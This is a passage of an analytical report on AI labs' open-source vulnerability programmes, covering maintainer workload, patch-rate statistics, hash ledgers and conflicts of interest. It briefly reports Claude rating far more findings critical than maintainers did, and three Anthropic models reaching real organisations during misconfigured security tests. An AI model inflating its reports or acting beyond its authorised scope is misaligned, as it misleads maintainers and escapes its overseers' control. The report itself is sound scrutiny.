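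The labs also send their patches in good faith, so these ordinary mistakes are the closer comparison. Reviewers could miss such mistakes more easily if they relax when they see a well-known sender's name. The re-examination also took a lot of work, because developers had to recheck hundreds of changes they had already accepted. If a lab discovers that one of its models makes a particular mistake, the projects that merged its patches may have to do the same, although labels would shorten the work.

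### The kernel's reviewers

The Linux kernel has many more reviewers than curl, but its maintainers describe similar problems. Willison (2026) quotes Tarreau as saying in April that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers. The list was also receiving duplicates every day, which had never happened before.

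In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He asked people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and "create a patch too", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He wanted them to add to the model's work rather than pass on a report they did not understand.

In July a contributor sent three fixes for a USB driver. Claude had found the bugs and written the patches and their descriptions. The contributor had run the build, reviewed the results and signed off on them. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *usbio*, objected that the model had done all the work and could not be relied on to be correct. He added that, on average, only two thirds of the patches he sees from language models are proper.

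His other estimates are similar. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman put the best models' error rate at a quarter, and in August he wrote that at least a third of their results were "flat out wrong or harmful". These are one reviewer's impressions, and probably few of the patches he saw came from a lab's own programme. Still, his estimates are not far from Team Atlanta's figure of roughly 20% for the best agents. If one in three patches is wrong, a maintainer with 30 to review can expect ten bad ones but doesn't know which, so all 30 need a full review.

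Posting as gregkh (2026), Kroah-Hartman announced in August that he would reject AI patches in the kernel's "staging" area, except for security fixes that the contributor had tested on the actual hardware. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) explains that staging exists partly to give new developers easy problems to learn on. The ban is sensible there because newcomers who learn by fixing small things can later become reviewers, and the kernel needs reviewers more than it needs tidy staging code.

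### Maintainers who were pleased

Trail of Bits' reports to aiohttp went much more smoothly. The project's maintainers fixed seven of the eight flaws in a single five-hour window. In one flaw, cookies could apply to more websites than they should after a program saved and reloaded them. In another, aiohttp could send login credentials in response to a request from the wrong site. The maintainers wrote the fixes themselves, working from Trail of Bits' accurate account of each problem. Trail of Bits credits the maintainers for the speed, which is also a good argument for putting effort into reports.

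Other participants in Patch the Planet praise the programme on its recruitment page. One writes that the programme's reports were better than any others the project had received that year, with correct reproducers and an accurate account of the impact. Another was glad to hand over triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. A third liked getting all the essential details without the "excessive verbiage, noise, and overconfidence" of reports written by language models.

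Trail of Bits chose these nine testimonials, and the maintainers are anonymous. The testimonials are good evidence of what maintainers value, but not of how often the programme provides it. Even the satisfied maintainers mention a backlog. One project now has "hundreds of actionable bug reports", and a maintainer of another expects to need a while to get through the findings. Stenberg has no reason to flatter the labs, so his account is more informative, but curl may be a harder test than most projects because so many people have already searched it for bugs.

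The two experiences probably differ largely because of who did the explaining. Trail of Bits' engineers worked alongside each project, while curl received an automated email. In a comment on *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the founder of AISLE, a start-up that has found many vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and curl, also lists earning maintainers' trust and getting patches accepted among the hardest parts of the work.

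### Writing down what counts as a vulnerability

A written threat model can prevent some bad reports. Tarreau's threat model lists the kernel's basic guarantees, for example that one unprivileged user cannot read another's private files. It also lists common claims that are not security bugs, including attacks that require already having administrator privileges, most crashes caused by mounting a malicious file system image, and attacks that need a fake USB device. Maintainers still want these problems reported, but as ordinary bugs.

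Under Tarreau's rules, AI-assisted reports should include a short plain-text summary, consequences that the reporter can verify, a working reproducer, and a tested fix. He suggests that if the hardware is too rare for anyone to test the fix, the problem is probably not a security bug. He also discourages reports about code that has a single maintainer and has not changed for over a year, because such code probably has almost no users.

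Python similarly requires reporters to check the relevant threat model first and describe the flaw in a few sentences, ideally with a minimal patch. They must leave out any severity rating because the security team decides that. This is a simple remedy for inflated ratings, and a lab could adopt it for every project by sending the facts that determine severity without a rating. Python also suggests including a script that shows whether the vulnerability is still present. Seth Larson, a member of Python's security team, recommends turning it into a permanent test (Larson, 2026, *Learning from the not-so-secret Python security cabal*).

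Larson also warns that language models evaluate only what is in source control. They may therefore miss a threat model on a separate website, so a project should keep it beside the code and mention it in AGENTS.md. For the invented image library, the file might read as follows.

```text
# AGENTS.md (invented example)
Before reporting a vulnerability, read docs/threat-model.md.

For the image library, image files count as hostile, but the programs that call the library do not. A bug is high severity if a file can make the library write outside a buffer, and low severity if a file can crash the program that opens it. A problem is not a vulnerability if it needs a null pointer from the caller or happens only in a debug build.

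Search open issues for the same function before filing a report.
Begin with three sentences written by a person. Attach a reproducer.
```

Under these criteria, the overflow in `image_alloc` is a high-severity vulnerability because a hostile file can trigger it. A crash when a program passes a null pointer to `image_alloc` is an ordinary bug because only the trusted caller can cause it. Without these criteria, a model might well rate both as critical. The instructed search of open issues should also be easy to automate. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicates, especially when they compare the affected lines of code.

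Curl's documentation already described the behaviour behind all three false alarms in the Mythos report. A lab can catch many such false alarms before sending a report by having a model compare each finding with the project's documentation and a person check the result.

Stenberg asks that a person write the first paragraph of a report, briefly explaining the problem and the harm it does. He argues that anyone who can't write that paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also wants a patch, even one that is only 80% right, because it helps the team understand the problem. He expects the reporter to stay available, sometimes for months, to discuss the severity, improve the patch and check the advisory. A lab that sends automated reports would need to name an engineer to do this.

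## Counting how many findings become fixes

Stenberg could account for each of curl's 45 findings. When a programme sends thousands of reports to hundreds of projects, outsiders must rely on totals, nearly all of which come from the company running the programme. These totals fall steeply from a model's unverified findings to merged fixes, so the success rate depends heavily on which stage the count starts from.

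### Anthropic's scanning

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. The table compares its dashboard of 2 November 2026 with the version that Anthropic published on 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
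| Reported directly, without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 (281 projects) | 5,087 (680 projects) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported findings that had been patched doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%. But the number still unpatched almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent reports much faster than maintainers released fixes.

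Maintainers are one bottleneck, and reporting findings to them is another. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others.

Maintainers had responded to 91% of reports in May but only 71% in November. In May, all the direct reports had gone to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. By November, Anthropic was apparently also sending some to maintainers who hadn't asked, who are presumably slower to respond.

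In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. A similar calculation for November gives more than four years, because Anthropic had added about 15,000 candidates since May but only 3,491 reports. This calculation is crude, because many candidates will never warrant a report, and Anthropic's removal of duplicates makes its pace look slower than it was. Still, some real flaws will probably go unreported for a long time.

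### The other programmes

After the first week of Patch the Planet, in June 2026, Trail of Bits counted 64 pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 37. These counts included new tests and features as well as security fixes, but excluded most of the work on private reports.

By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Of these, 679 had a patch. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, and 207 were still open. Those two numbers add up to 679, so the count includes no refused patches. Maintainers may have refused none, or the count may exclude those they refused.

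The remaining 1,376 issues are labelled "reported + confirmed". But Trail of Bits noted that its total in a slightly earlier count included reports closed during triage. Every report without a patch was in the "confirmed" group, so that group must have included any closed reports.

GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, called Codename MDASH, was much smaller. Wolf and Cochran report that it reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in a release.

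Microsoft also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE records from 59 reports. The researchers demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Google has published the least data on how many findings become fixes. Popa and Flynn reported a total of 72 CodeMender fixes, and Kilian and Ingram's later announcement did not update it. Neither announcement includes the number of patches submitted.

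| Programme and date | Reports | Fixes | Fixes as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scanning, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 patched upstream | 12.4% |
| Patch the Planet, early November 2026 | 2,055 | 472 merged | 23.0% |
| MDASH pilot, 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 fixed, 14 of them released | 55.6% |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel, 11 November 2026 | 59 | 38 merged | 64.4% |
| CodeMender, October 2025 | Not published | 72 merged | Unknown |

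### Why a ranking would mislead

The MDASH pilot's rate in the last column is more than four times that of Anthropic's programme, but most of the apparent difference comes from where the count begins. The pilot's 99 reports are what remained after people had discarded thousands of findings. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, maintainers fixed under 3% of the raw findings, compared with 1.7% for Anthropic. Patch the Planet's rate likewise rises from 23% to 70% if one counts only the issues that have a patch.

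Press coverage has confused these denominators. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* summarised the May figures as more than 10,000 critical flaws in 1,000 open source projects, with only 97 patched. According to Anthropic, its partners had found those 10,000 high or critical severity flaws in their own software. The 97 patches were for flaws among the 1,596, of every severity, that Anthropic had reported to open source projects.

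Severity also affects the rate. In May, by Anthropic's estimate, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. A programme that reported only severe flaws would therefore have a much higher patch rate, even with the same maintainers.

The projects' maintainers also differ in how willing they are to take part. Maintainers apply to join Patch the Planet and get an engineer for a week. GitHub and Microsoft drew their six projects from the recipients of a GitHub security fund. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, including some that presumably never asked for them and have nobody free to answer.

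A single project can also shift a programme's overall rate. Trail of Bits lists well over a hundred issues in Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, many involving malformed data that makes it stop recording. Two entries about a short "OXM value" in the OpenFlow protocol look like the same bug. If Scapy's maintainers merged a large batch of fixes, Patch the Planet's overall rate would jump even if nothing changed for the other projects.

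### How growth keeps the rate low

The age of the reports matters too. Suppose a lab sends 100 reports on 1 January, doubles the number each month through June, and then stops. Maintainers fix every bug exactly two months after they hear of it.

| Date | Reports sent so far | Bugs fixed so far | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 700 | 100 | 14% |
| 1 April | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| 1 May | 3,100 | 700 | 23% |
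| 1 June | 6,300 | 1,500 | 24% |
| 1 July | 6,300 | 3,100 | 49% |
| 1 August | 6,300 | 6,300 | 100% |

If the lab had kept doubling its reports, the share would never have reached 25%. In general, if the total number of reports doubles every *T* days and each fix takes *D* days, the share fixed approaches 2^(−*D*/*T*). Here *D* is twice *T*, so the limit is a quarter. The low rate in June was not the maintainers' fault, since they fixed every bug on schedule. To do so, they had to fix twice as many bugs each month as the month before, which few real projects could do.

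The number of vulnerability reports is growing unusually fast. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from a Linux Foundation project that funds open source security, cites 88,601 CVE records published in 2026 by 29 October, up 125.3% from the same date a year earlier.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and security writer Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that something about the data was "fishy". At the time, a reasonable explanation was that the reports were recent. Anthropic pointed out that most were still early in their 90-day window, and that it was probably missing patches maintainers had released without an advisory. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

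By November, most of the gap could no longer be explained by how recent the reports were. If maintainers had fixed every flaw within 90 days, the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May would all have had patches before the end of August. But on 2 November Anthropic counted only 629 patches in total, including those for newer reports, so at most 39% of the findings reported by May had a known patch more than five months later. The true share could be higher if Anthropic later withdrew many of those reports or has missed many patches, but it would take a lot of both to bring the share close to 100%.

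### What "valid" and "patched upstream" leave out

Anthropic calls a finding valid when an outside firm has judged it to be a real vulnerability, whether or not the maintainers agree. Curl's team, for example, classed most of the scanner's findings as ordinary bugs.

Severity ratings have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude and the firms chose the same severity for 88.0% of 1,868 findings, but agreement was lower at the top of the scale, where the firms downgraded 132 of the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical. The comparison also covers only findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic prioritizes severe findings for reporting, so many that the firms downgraded may never have entered the ledger. In May, when Anthropic described everything assessed by then, reviewers had confirmed the severity of only 62.4% of the findings Claude had rated high or critical.

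Maintainers disagree with Claude's severity ratings more often. Garrity (2026) compared the two in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* at about the end of August. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic explains that Claude often doesn't know a project's own severity rules. This is a good reason to publish the maintainers' ratings more prominently than Claude's.

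"Patched upstream" is also imprecise, because Anthropic defines it in two ways. On its dashboard, the term means a fix that maintainers have created and released, but in its glossary, it means only that a patch "has landed" after the report. The difference can be large, as in the MDASH pilot, which had 55 fixes and 14 releases. Neither definition distinguishes a patch that Anthropic proposed from one that the maintainers wrote, so the 629 is not a count of patches contributed by Anthropic. Somebody else's report of the same flaw may also have prompted some of those fixes.

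A count of patches also includes bad ones, so PHP's incomplete October fix would have counted as a success. It doesn't measure how many users are safe either. Anthropic warns that an upstream patch may not be widely installed, as happened with the wolfSSL fix in Debian.

### What the ledger of hashes can prove

Anthropic can't publish details of unfixed flaws, so outsiders can't check most of its findings directly. It partly addresses this with a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

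A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a document and publishes only its hash. An attacker can't work backwards from the hash without guessing the whole document exactly. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger. In Python this takes three lines:

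```python
import hashlib
data = open("preimage.json", "rb").read()
print(hashlib.sha3_512(data).hexdigest())
```

If the strings match, Anthropic has not changed the document since it computed the hash. The document includes the project's name, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time. Anthropic therefore can't quietly rewrite a vague finding after somebody else publishes a better one, or falsely claim that Claude's original rating was lower.

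The match does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. Independent evidence of the date exists only if somebody outside the company saved a copy of the ledger. Garrity noticed that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, by about the end of August, so even a saved copy might establish the date only to within a few months.

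A hash also can't prove that a finding is real, that a model found it without help, or that the ledger includes all of Anthropic's mistakes. The committed document has no field for a proposed patch, so readers can't use it to check whether Anthropic's suggested fix was any good.

When Anthropic withdraws a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn but never removes the hash, which makes it harder to hide failures among the findings it lists. Garrity found 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were valid. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits the finding and gives it a new hash, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean the finding was invalid.

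The other discrepancy he noted is harder to dismiss. The dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, while the ledger listed 202. The ledger may have lagged behind, but an outsider could check fewer than half of the patches Anthropic claimed.

### More informative measures

The most useful addition would be the time to fix, broken down by severity and by the month the flaw was reported. In May, Anthropic said high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to fix on average. But 455 of the 530 such flaws it had reported had no patch yet, and the average presumably left them out. If maintainers fix five flaws in two weeks and leave another five open for a year, the average for the fixed flaws is still two weeks.

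A lab could instead publish the share of severe flaws reported in June that had a released fix after 30, 90 and 180 days. For each interval, it should leave out any group of reports that is not yet that old. This would remove the effect of growth in the number of reports, and labs should already have most of the dates they need.

Labs should also publish how long they take to report flaws to maintainers after finding them. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so those reports took up maintainers' time without making anyone safer.

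The biggest gap in the published figures is the time maintainers spend. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the MDASH projects, told 商傳媒 that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could begin. At that rate, the pilot's 99 reports would have taken 50 to 100 hours to read, or roughly one to two hours for each of the 55 fixes. The pilot's checked reports were apparently quicker to deal with, but a full count should also include the time spent writing, testing and releasing fixes, and handling false alarms and duplicates. A lab could pay a sample of maintainers, including some who had stopped replying, to record their time.

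A lab should count how many of its patches maintainers merged unchanged, merged after edits, replaced with their own or refused, and how many later needed another fix. None of the totals above separates these outcomes. A lab that sent 100 patches and had 60 merged unchanged would probably save maintainers more work than one that sent 1,000 and had 100 merged after heavy rewriting, although the second could advertise more fixes.

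Finally, a lab could track its fixes for the most serious vulnerabilities downstream, for example by recording when the main Linux distributions ship them. Package registries that count downloads by version could show how quickly developers move to the fixed version, but not whether devices such as routers have received the update.

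## Conflicts of interest and how to check for them

A maintainer can judge a patch on its merits, whoever sent it, but it is much harder to judge what a lab has left out, such as flaws it hasn't reported or projects it chose not to examine. The labs have commercial reasons to make those choices in their own favour. These incentives are not evidence that they do, and for some of these conflicts the evidence suggests they don't.

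### Selling the tools that the findings advertise

When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google makes an impressive discovery in open source code, the discovery also advertises a product the company sells. Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at the usual price per token (a small unit of text). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced this alongside new support for open source. OpenAI has Codex Security, and Google sells CodeMender.

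This tempts a lab to choose work that makes a striking announcement. Finding a 23-year-old bug in a famous operating system promotes a model better than spending a month helping a small project through its backlog. Even OpenAI's launch announcement for Patch the Planet, a programme for fixing flaws, included a long list of discoveries from its other work. For example, GPT-5.5-Cyber had flagged hundreds of issues in the Linux kernel and produced 24 exploits that gave an ordinary user more control of the machine than they should have. OpenAI did not say how many of those flaws had a fix. Kotsovinos and Flynn similarly used the post announcing Google's donation to praise Big Sleep and CodeMender.

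*New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), by the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, argues that labs should not treat open source as a testing ground or use disclosures as "leverage to win enterprise contracts". It gives no example of a contract won that way. The severity ratings are more concrete evidence, since Claude rated far more findings high or critical than maintainers did. Claude may have made this error because it lacked information about each project's rules, but Anthropic still benefits whenever a headline uses Claude's ratings.

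The labs can reply that sales pay for the free work, and that a fix protects users whatever the motive. This is a good defence of any particular fix. OpenAI's list includes a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before a hacking competition. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. OpenAI got publicity from a fix that also made the browser safer for its users. But the defence doesn't cover work that a lab skipped because it would have attracted little publicity.

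### Relieving a problem that the same models cause

When the labs and other companies gave $12.5 million to open source security in March 2026, It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security to Fix a Problem* (2026) argued that the donors' own products were partly to blame for the problem the money was meant to address. Even the Linux Foundation's official announcement (2026) included a version of this criticism. In it, Greg Kroah-Hartman said that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" that AI tools were causing for open source security teams. He added that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), one of the two bodies managing the money, had the resources to help overworked maintainers process the security reports.

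Some of the donors agree that advanced AI models are creating the problem. Stormy Peters of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in the same announcement that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner, has written that models like GPT-5.5-Cyber can produce "a firehose of security findings" (Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*).

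A lab can earn money both from someone who uses a subscription to send curl twenty careless reports and from a company that buys a model to sort such reports. The lab doesn't pay for the time the maintainer loses. Attackers can use the models too. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's own security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

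A lab's best reply is that holding back alone would achieve little, because people would use a competitor's model. Labs also restrict what the public can do with their models, and Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Competition explains why a lab keeps selling its model, but the lab is still responsible for reducing the damage. It could have its ordinary chatbot ask for a reproducer and check the project's threat model before drafting any vulnerability report. This would probably save maintainers more time than a small grant, but it might annoy some paying users.

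### Deciding who gets the strongest models

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only about fifty partners in April 2026. OpenAI criticised this, but then limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Even maintainers in OpenAI's support scheme get Codex Security only after a case-by-case review (OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source*).

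The security argument for these limits is strong. Techzine points out that if anyone could use such models without safeguards, attackers could exploit far more flaws, and much faster. Since August, Anthropic has responded by giving more people the model's results without access to the model. For instance, a customer might receive a proposed patch but be unable to request an exploit. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) supports this caution with an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which three of its models reached real organisations during badly configured security tests.

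But restricting access to a model also makes it more valuable and lets the company decide who is protected first. Large companies with existing ties to a lab are easier to verify than a volunteer who maintains a library from home. Stenberg never received the access to Mythos Preview that the Linux Foundation had offered him. The Next Web reports that Europe got access only after a "standoff".

The dates show a smaller advantage for paying customers. From 21 August, enterprise customers could run Mythos 5 on their own code whenever they liked. Open source projects could not enrol in OSS Scanner until 8 October, and Anthropic decides when to scan them. This does not prove that Anthropic puts sales first, since OSS Scanner is free and some projects had already received findings through Project Glasswing. It is still a reason for labs to publish their criteria for access, how many applicants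 they refuse, and how long unpaid maintainers wait compared with customers.

Governments also influence access. In June 2026 the US administration applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled customer access. Priyadarshini reports in *The maker of ChatGPT wants to make open-source projects less of a...* that Anthropic disabled access to Mythos 5 too. By August Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos again, working with the US government to reach organisations that protect critical infrastructure. A maintainer outside the US has little reason to assume these decisions will take their users into account.

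### Keeping a stock of unreported flaws

Anthropic can't report bugs as fast as the outside firms confirm them. On 2 November 2026, at most about 4,100 confirmed bugs were waiting to be reported, based on the totals on Anthropic's dashboard. The outside firms had not reviewed about 31,600 other candidates, though Anthropic had sent some of those directly to maintainers.

A list like this would be extremely useful to a criminal or an intelligence agency, so who can read it matters as much as how quickly it shrinks. The six outside firms see the findings they check. Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy to notify maintainers as soon as possible, but the policy does not specify who else may learn of a flaw before them.

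#### Partners and governments

Project Glasswing's partners originally worked under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic has since loosened. Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that the partners had asked for the agreements and that wider sharing would help defenders (Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*). The change is probably good for most defenders, but more people may now know about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

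The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank among the authorities in a coordinated monitoring group. Regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing. The article also reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government. The article does not describe a case in which a government learned of an unfixed open source flaw before the maintainers did. But when a government finds a flaw in its own systems, the flaw will often be in an open source library, and some of its agencies would rather exploit it than see it fixed.

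The same could happen with ordinary customers. Anthropic describes Claude Security as scanning code that the customer owns, but most commercial software includes open source libraries. A bank that scans its payment system may find a flaw in one of them, fix its private copy and tell nobody. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring customers to report such flaws upstream.

#### Theft and delay

The labs are also targets. The Atlantic Council cites OpenAI's disclosure that an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library, affected an OpenAI developer tool in April 2026. The attack, which has links to North Korea, could have let the attackers abuse the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac software is genuine. Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code on 31 March, a week before it launched Project Glasswing. As far as either account shows, neither incident exposed a lab's stock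 of vulnerabilities, but both are reasons to ask how labs protect them.

The labs' best defence for delaying reports is that sending them all at once would overwhelm the maintainers. That justifies a queue, but not letting other people read the unsent reports. Someone else can also find the same flaw independently during the delay. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that Anthropic reported well after the start-up AISLE had supplied a fix.

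OSS Scanner shortens the queue by sending unchecked reports, but its terms are rather one-sided. According to KIberblick, the reports are Anthropic's confidential material, and maintainers must keep them secret until they have fixed the flaw. Maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch, while Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. The disclosure policy places no matching duty of secrecy on Anthropic. Despite the secrecy rule for maintainers, curl filed its 45 findings in a public tracker, so Anthropic has apparently either allowed exceptions or not enforced the rule.

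A lab could publish the number of unreported findings by severity and age, along with the kinds of organisation that can read them. It could also promise that no customer or government will get the details before the maintainers, list any exceptions, and let an outside auditor inspect the access records. The public ledger of hashes can't replace these measures, because a hash does not record who has read the document it was computed from.

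### Paying the firms that check the work

Anthropic hires the six firms that decide whether its findings are valid. It names them, but its dashboard does not show how much it pays them or how it calculates their fees. A firm paid for each bug it confirmed would have a reason to confirm doubtful ones. A firm paid by the hour would have less reason to, but would still want Anthropic to renew its contract.

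KIberblick raises the same concern about the trial of OSS Scanner, because the testers who normally check findings for Anthropic also judged the results. OpenAI's arrangement with Trail of Bits has a similar weakness, because Trail of Bits does the work, counts the results, and publishes both the counts and the praise on *From the maintainers*, the page where it recruits new projects.

There is some evidence that the firms are willing to contradict Anthropic, their client, since they downgraded many of the findings that Claude had rated critical. The firms also have reputations to protect, because maintainers will soon stop trusting a firm that sends them invalid findings. Someone has to pay for this work, and companies pay their own financial auditors too, although laws and professional rules govern those auditors.

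Maintainers are better judges because the labs don't employ them. KIberblick quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, who said that all but two of the 74 reports it received were valid and that five became CVEs. This supports Anthropic's claim that its findings are usually real, but few of them led to a public vulnerability record. Ouska's comment appeared in Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic chose which maintainer to quote.

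A more useful check would be to publish, for each firm, how many of its confirmed findings the maintainers later rejected or downgraded. Anthropic should already have most of this information. It could also send a random sample of findings to a second firm without revealing the first firm's verdicts, and have an outside party, such as a foundation, choose and pay the second firm.

### Giving credits instead of money

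The labs' support comes in several forms, and it is misleading to add them together.

| Support | Form | Amount | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants through the Linux Foundation, March 2026 | Cash | $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, to help maintainers |
| Anthropic's donations through Project Glasswing | Cash | $4 million | Open source security organisations |
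| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | Credits for Claude | $35 million | Organisations that help maintainers secure their software |
| OpenAI's Codex Open Source Fund | Mostly credits for OpenAI's models | $1 million | Open source projects and maintainers |
| OpenAI's subscriptions | ChatGPT Pro | Six months for each selected maintainer | Maintainers who apply |
| OpenAI's subsidy for Codex Security | Use of the scanner | About 20 trillion tokens | Users with open source or private code |

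AWS said it contributed $2.5 million of the $12.5 million. The Linux Foundation's announcement did not give the other donors' shares, so it doesn't show how much came from the three labs. The total is still large for this field, given that Alpha-Omega had made just over $20 million in grants in its whole history. If a full-time maintainer costs $150,000 a year, the money would employ about 83 of them for one year.

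Anthropic's $4 million may overlap with the March grants. College Simplified (2026), a website for students, reports that $2.5 million of it went to the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open source projects. If the $2.5 million was Anthropic's share of the March grants, the cash in the table totals $14 million rather than $16.5 million.

The 20 trillion tokens are harder to value. askhoma's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*, a repost of a press report, attributes the figure to Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's cybersecurity technology. The figure includes tokens for private code, and OpenAI has not said how many went to open source, so it does not measure help for open source. Token prices also vary greatly by model and between input and output.

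#### What credits can't buy

Maintainers can't pay their living expenses with Claude credits. The Next Web makes this criticism of Anthropic's fund, writing that "Credits are not maintainers" and that credits help projects that already have people to use them. A project whose only maintainer is exhausted needs another person far more than another scan.

Credits also cost a lab less than their face value if its normal prices are profitable, and they bring in future customers. A project may build its testing and review around ChatGPT Pro and then have to pay for it, or rebuild them, after six months. Priyadarshini reports that Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, wants Patch the Planet to show maintainers the upside of AI coding tools. That is reasonable, but it also helps sell the tools. A project that depends on one lab's model can also lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did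 in June.

Still, credits are useful for work that needs a lot of computing. Anthropic's fund will pay for patching live vulnerabilities, for automation that other projects can copy, and for designs that prevent whole classes of attack. OpenAI tells maintainers to code in whatever tools they prefer, and names several made by others. It has also supplied people through Patch the Planet, for which Trail of Bits put 25 engineers on a five-day opening sprint, or about 125 person-days of skilled work.

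A fairer offer would let maintainers choose between credits and cash. If most chose cash, the lab would learn something about how much they value its credits. A lab should also report cash and credits separately, and make sure anything a project builds with the credits also runs on a competitor's model.

Funding also creates a conflict, because the foundations that speak for open source now take money from companies they might need to criticise. Kroah-Hartman, a Linux Foundation fellow, put his objection in the foundation's own announcement of the grants, so the money has evidently not stopped him from objecting publicly, but people with less standing may be more careful about criticising funders.

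### Choosing and owning the targets

A lab chooses which projects to examine, and it has an interest in securing the software it uses. For example, it might scan vLLM, a library for running language models, before a library that matters mostly to hospitals. Companies have long fixed the open source code they depend on, which benefits everyone else who uses that code. If there is any harm, it is to projects that no lab needs, because labs may examine them later.

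Anthropic's public results show little sign of this bias. Of the 95 CVE records listed on its dashboard in early November, 37 were for wolfSSL, the office suite LibreOffice and the remote desktop program FreeRDP. Another was for DHIS2, a health information system. None was for a library for building or running AI models. A few were for software such as runc and Firecracker, which isolate programs from each other. Such software would be useful to a company running AI agents, but cloud companies in general need it too. The list leaves out flaws that are still secret, so the full set of targets could look different.

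OSS Scanner's admission rules create a clearer bias. Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to security, case by case, and recommends the service only to those already keeping up with serious reports. Two days after the launch, the nine enrolled projects included Bitcoin's main software and the package manager Homebrew. KIberblick complains that the service helps those who need it least, while a library that two people maintain after work has to wait for Anthropic's human reviewers. But sending that library many unchecked reports would probably make things worse. Giving small projects an engineer, as Patch the Planet does, would be better.

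#### When a lab owns the project

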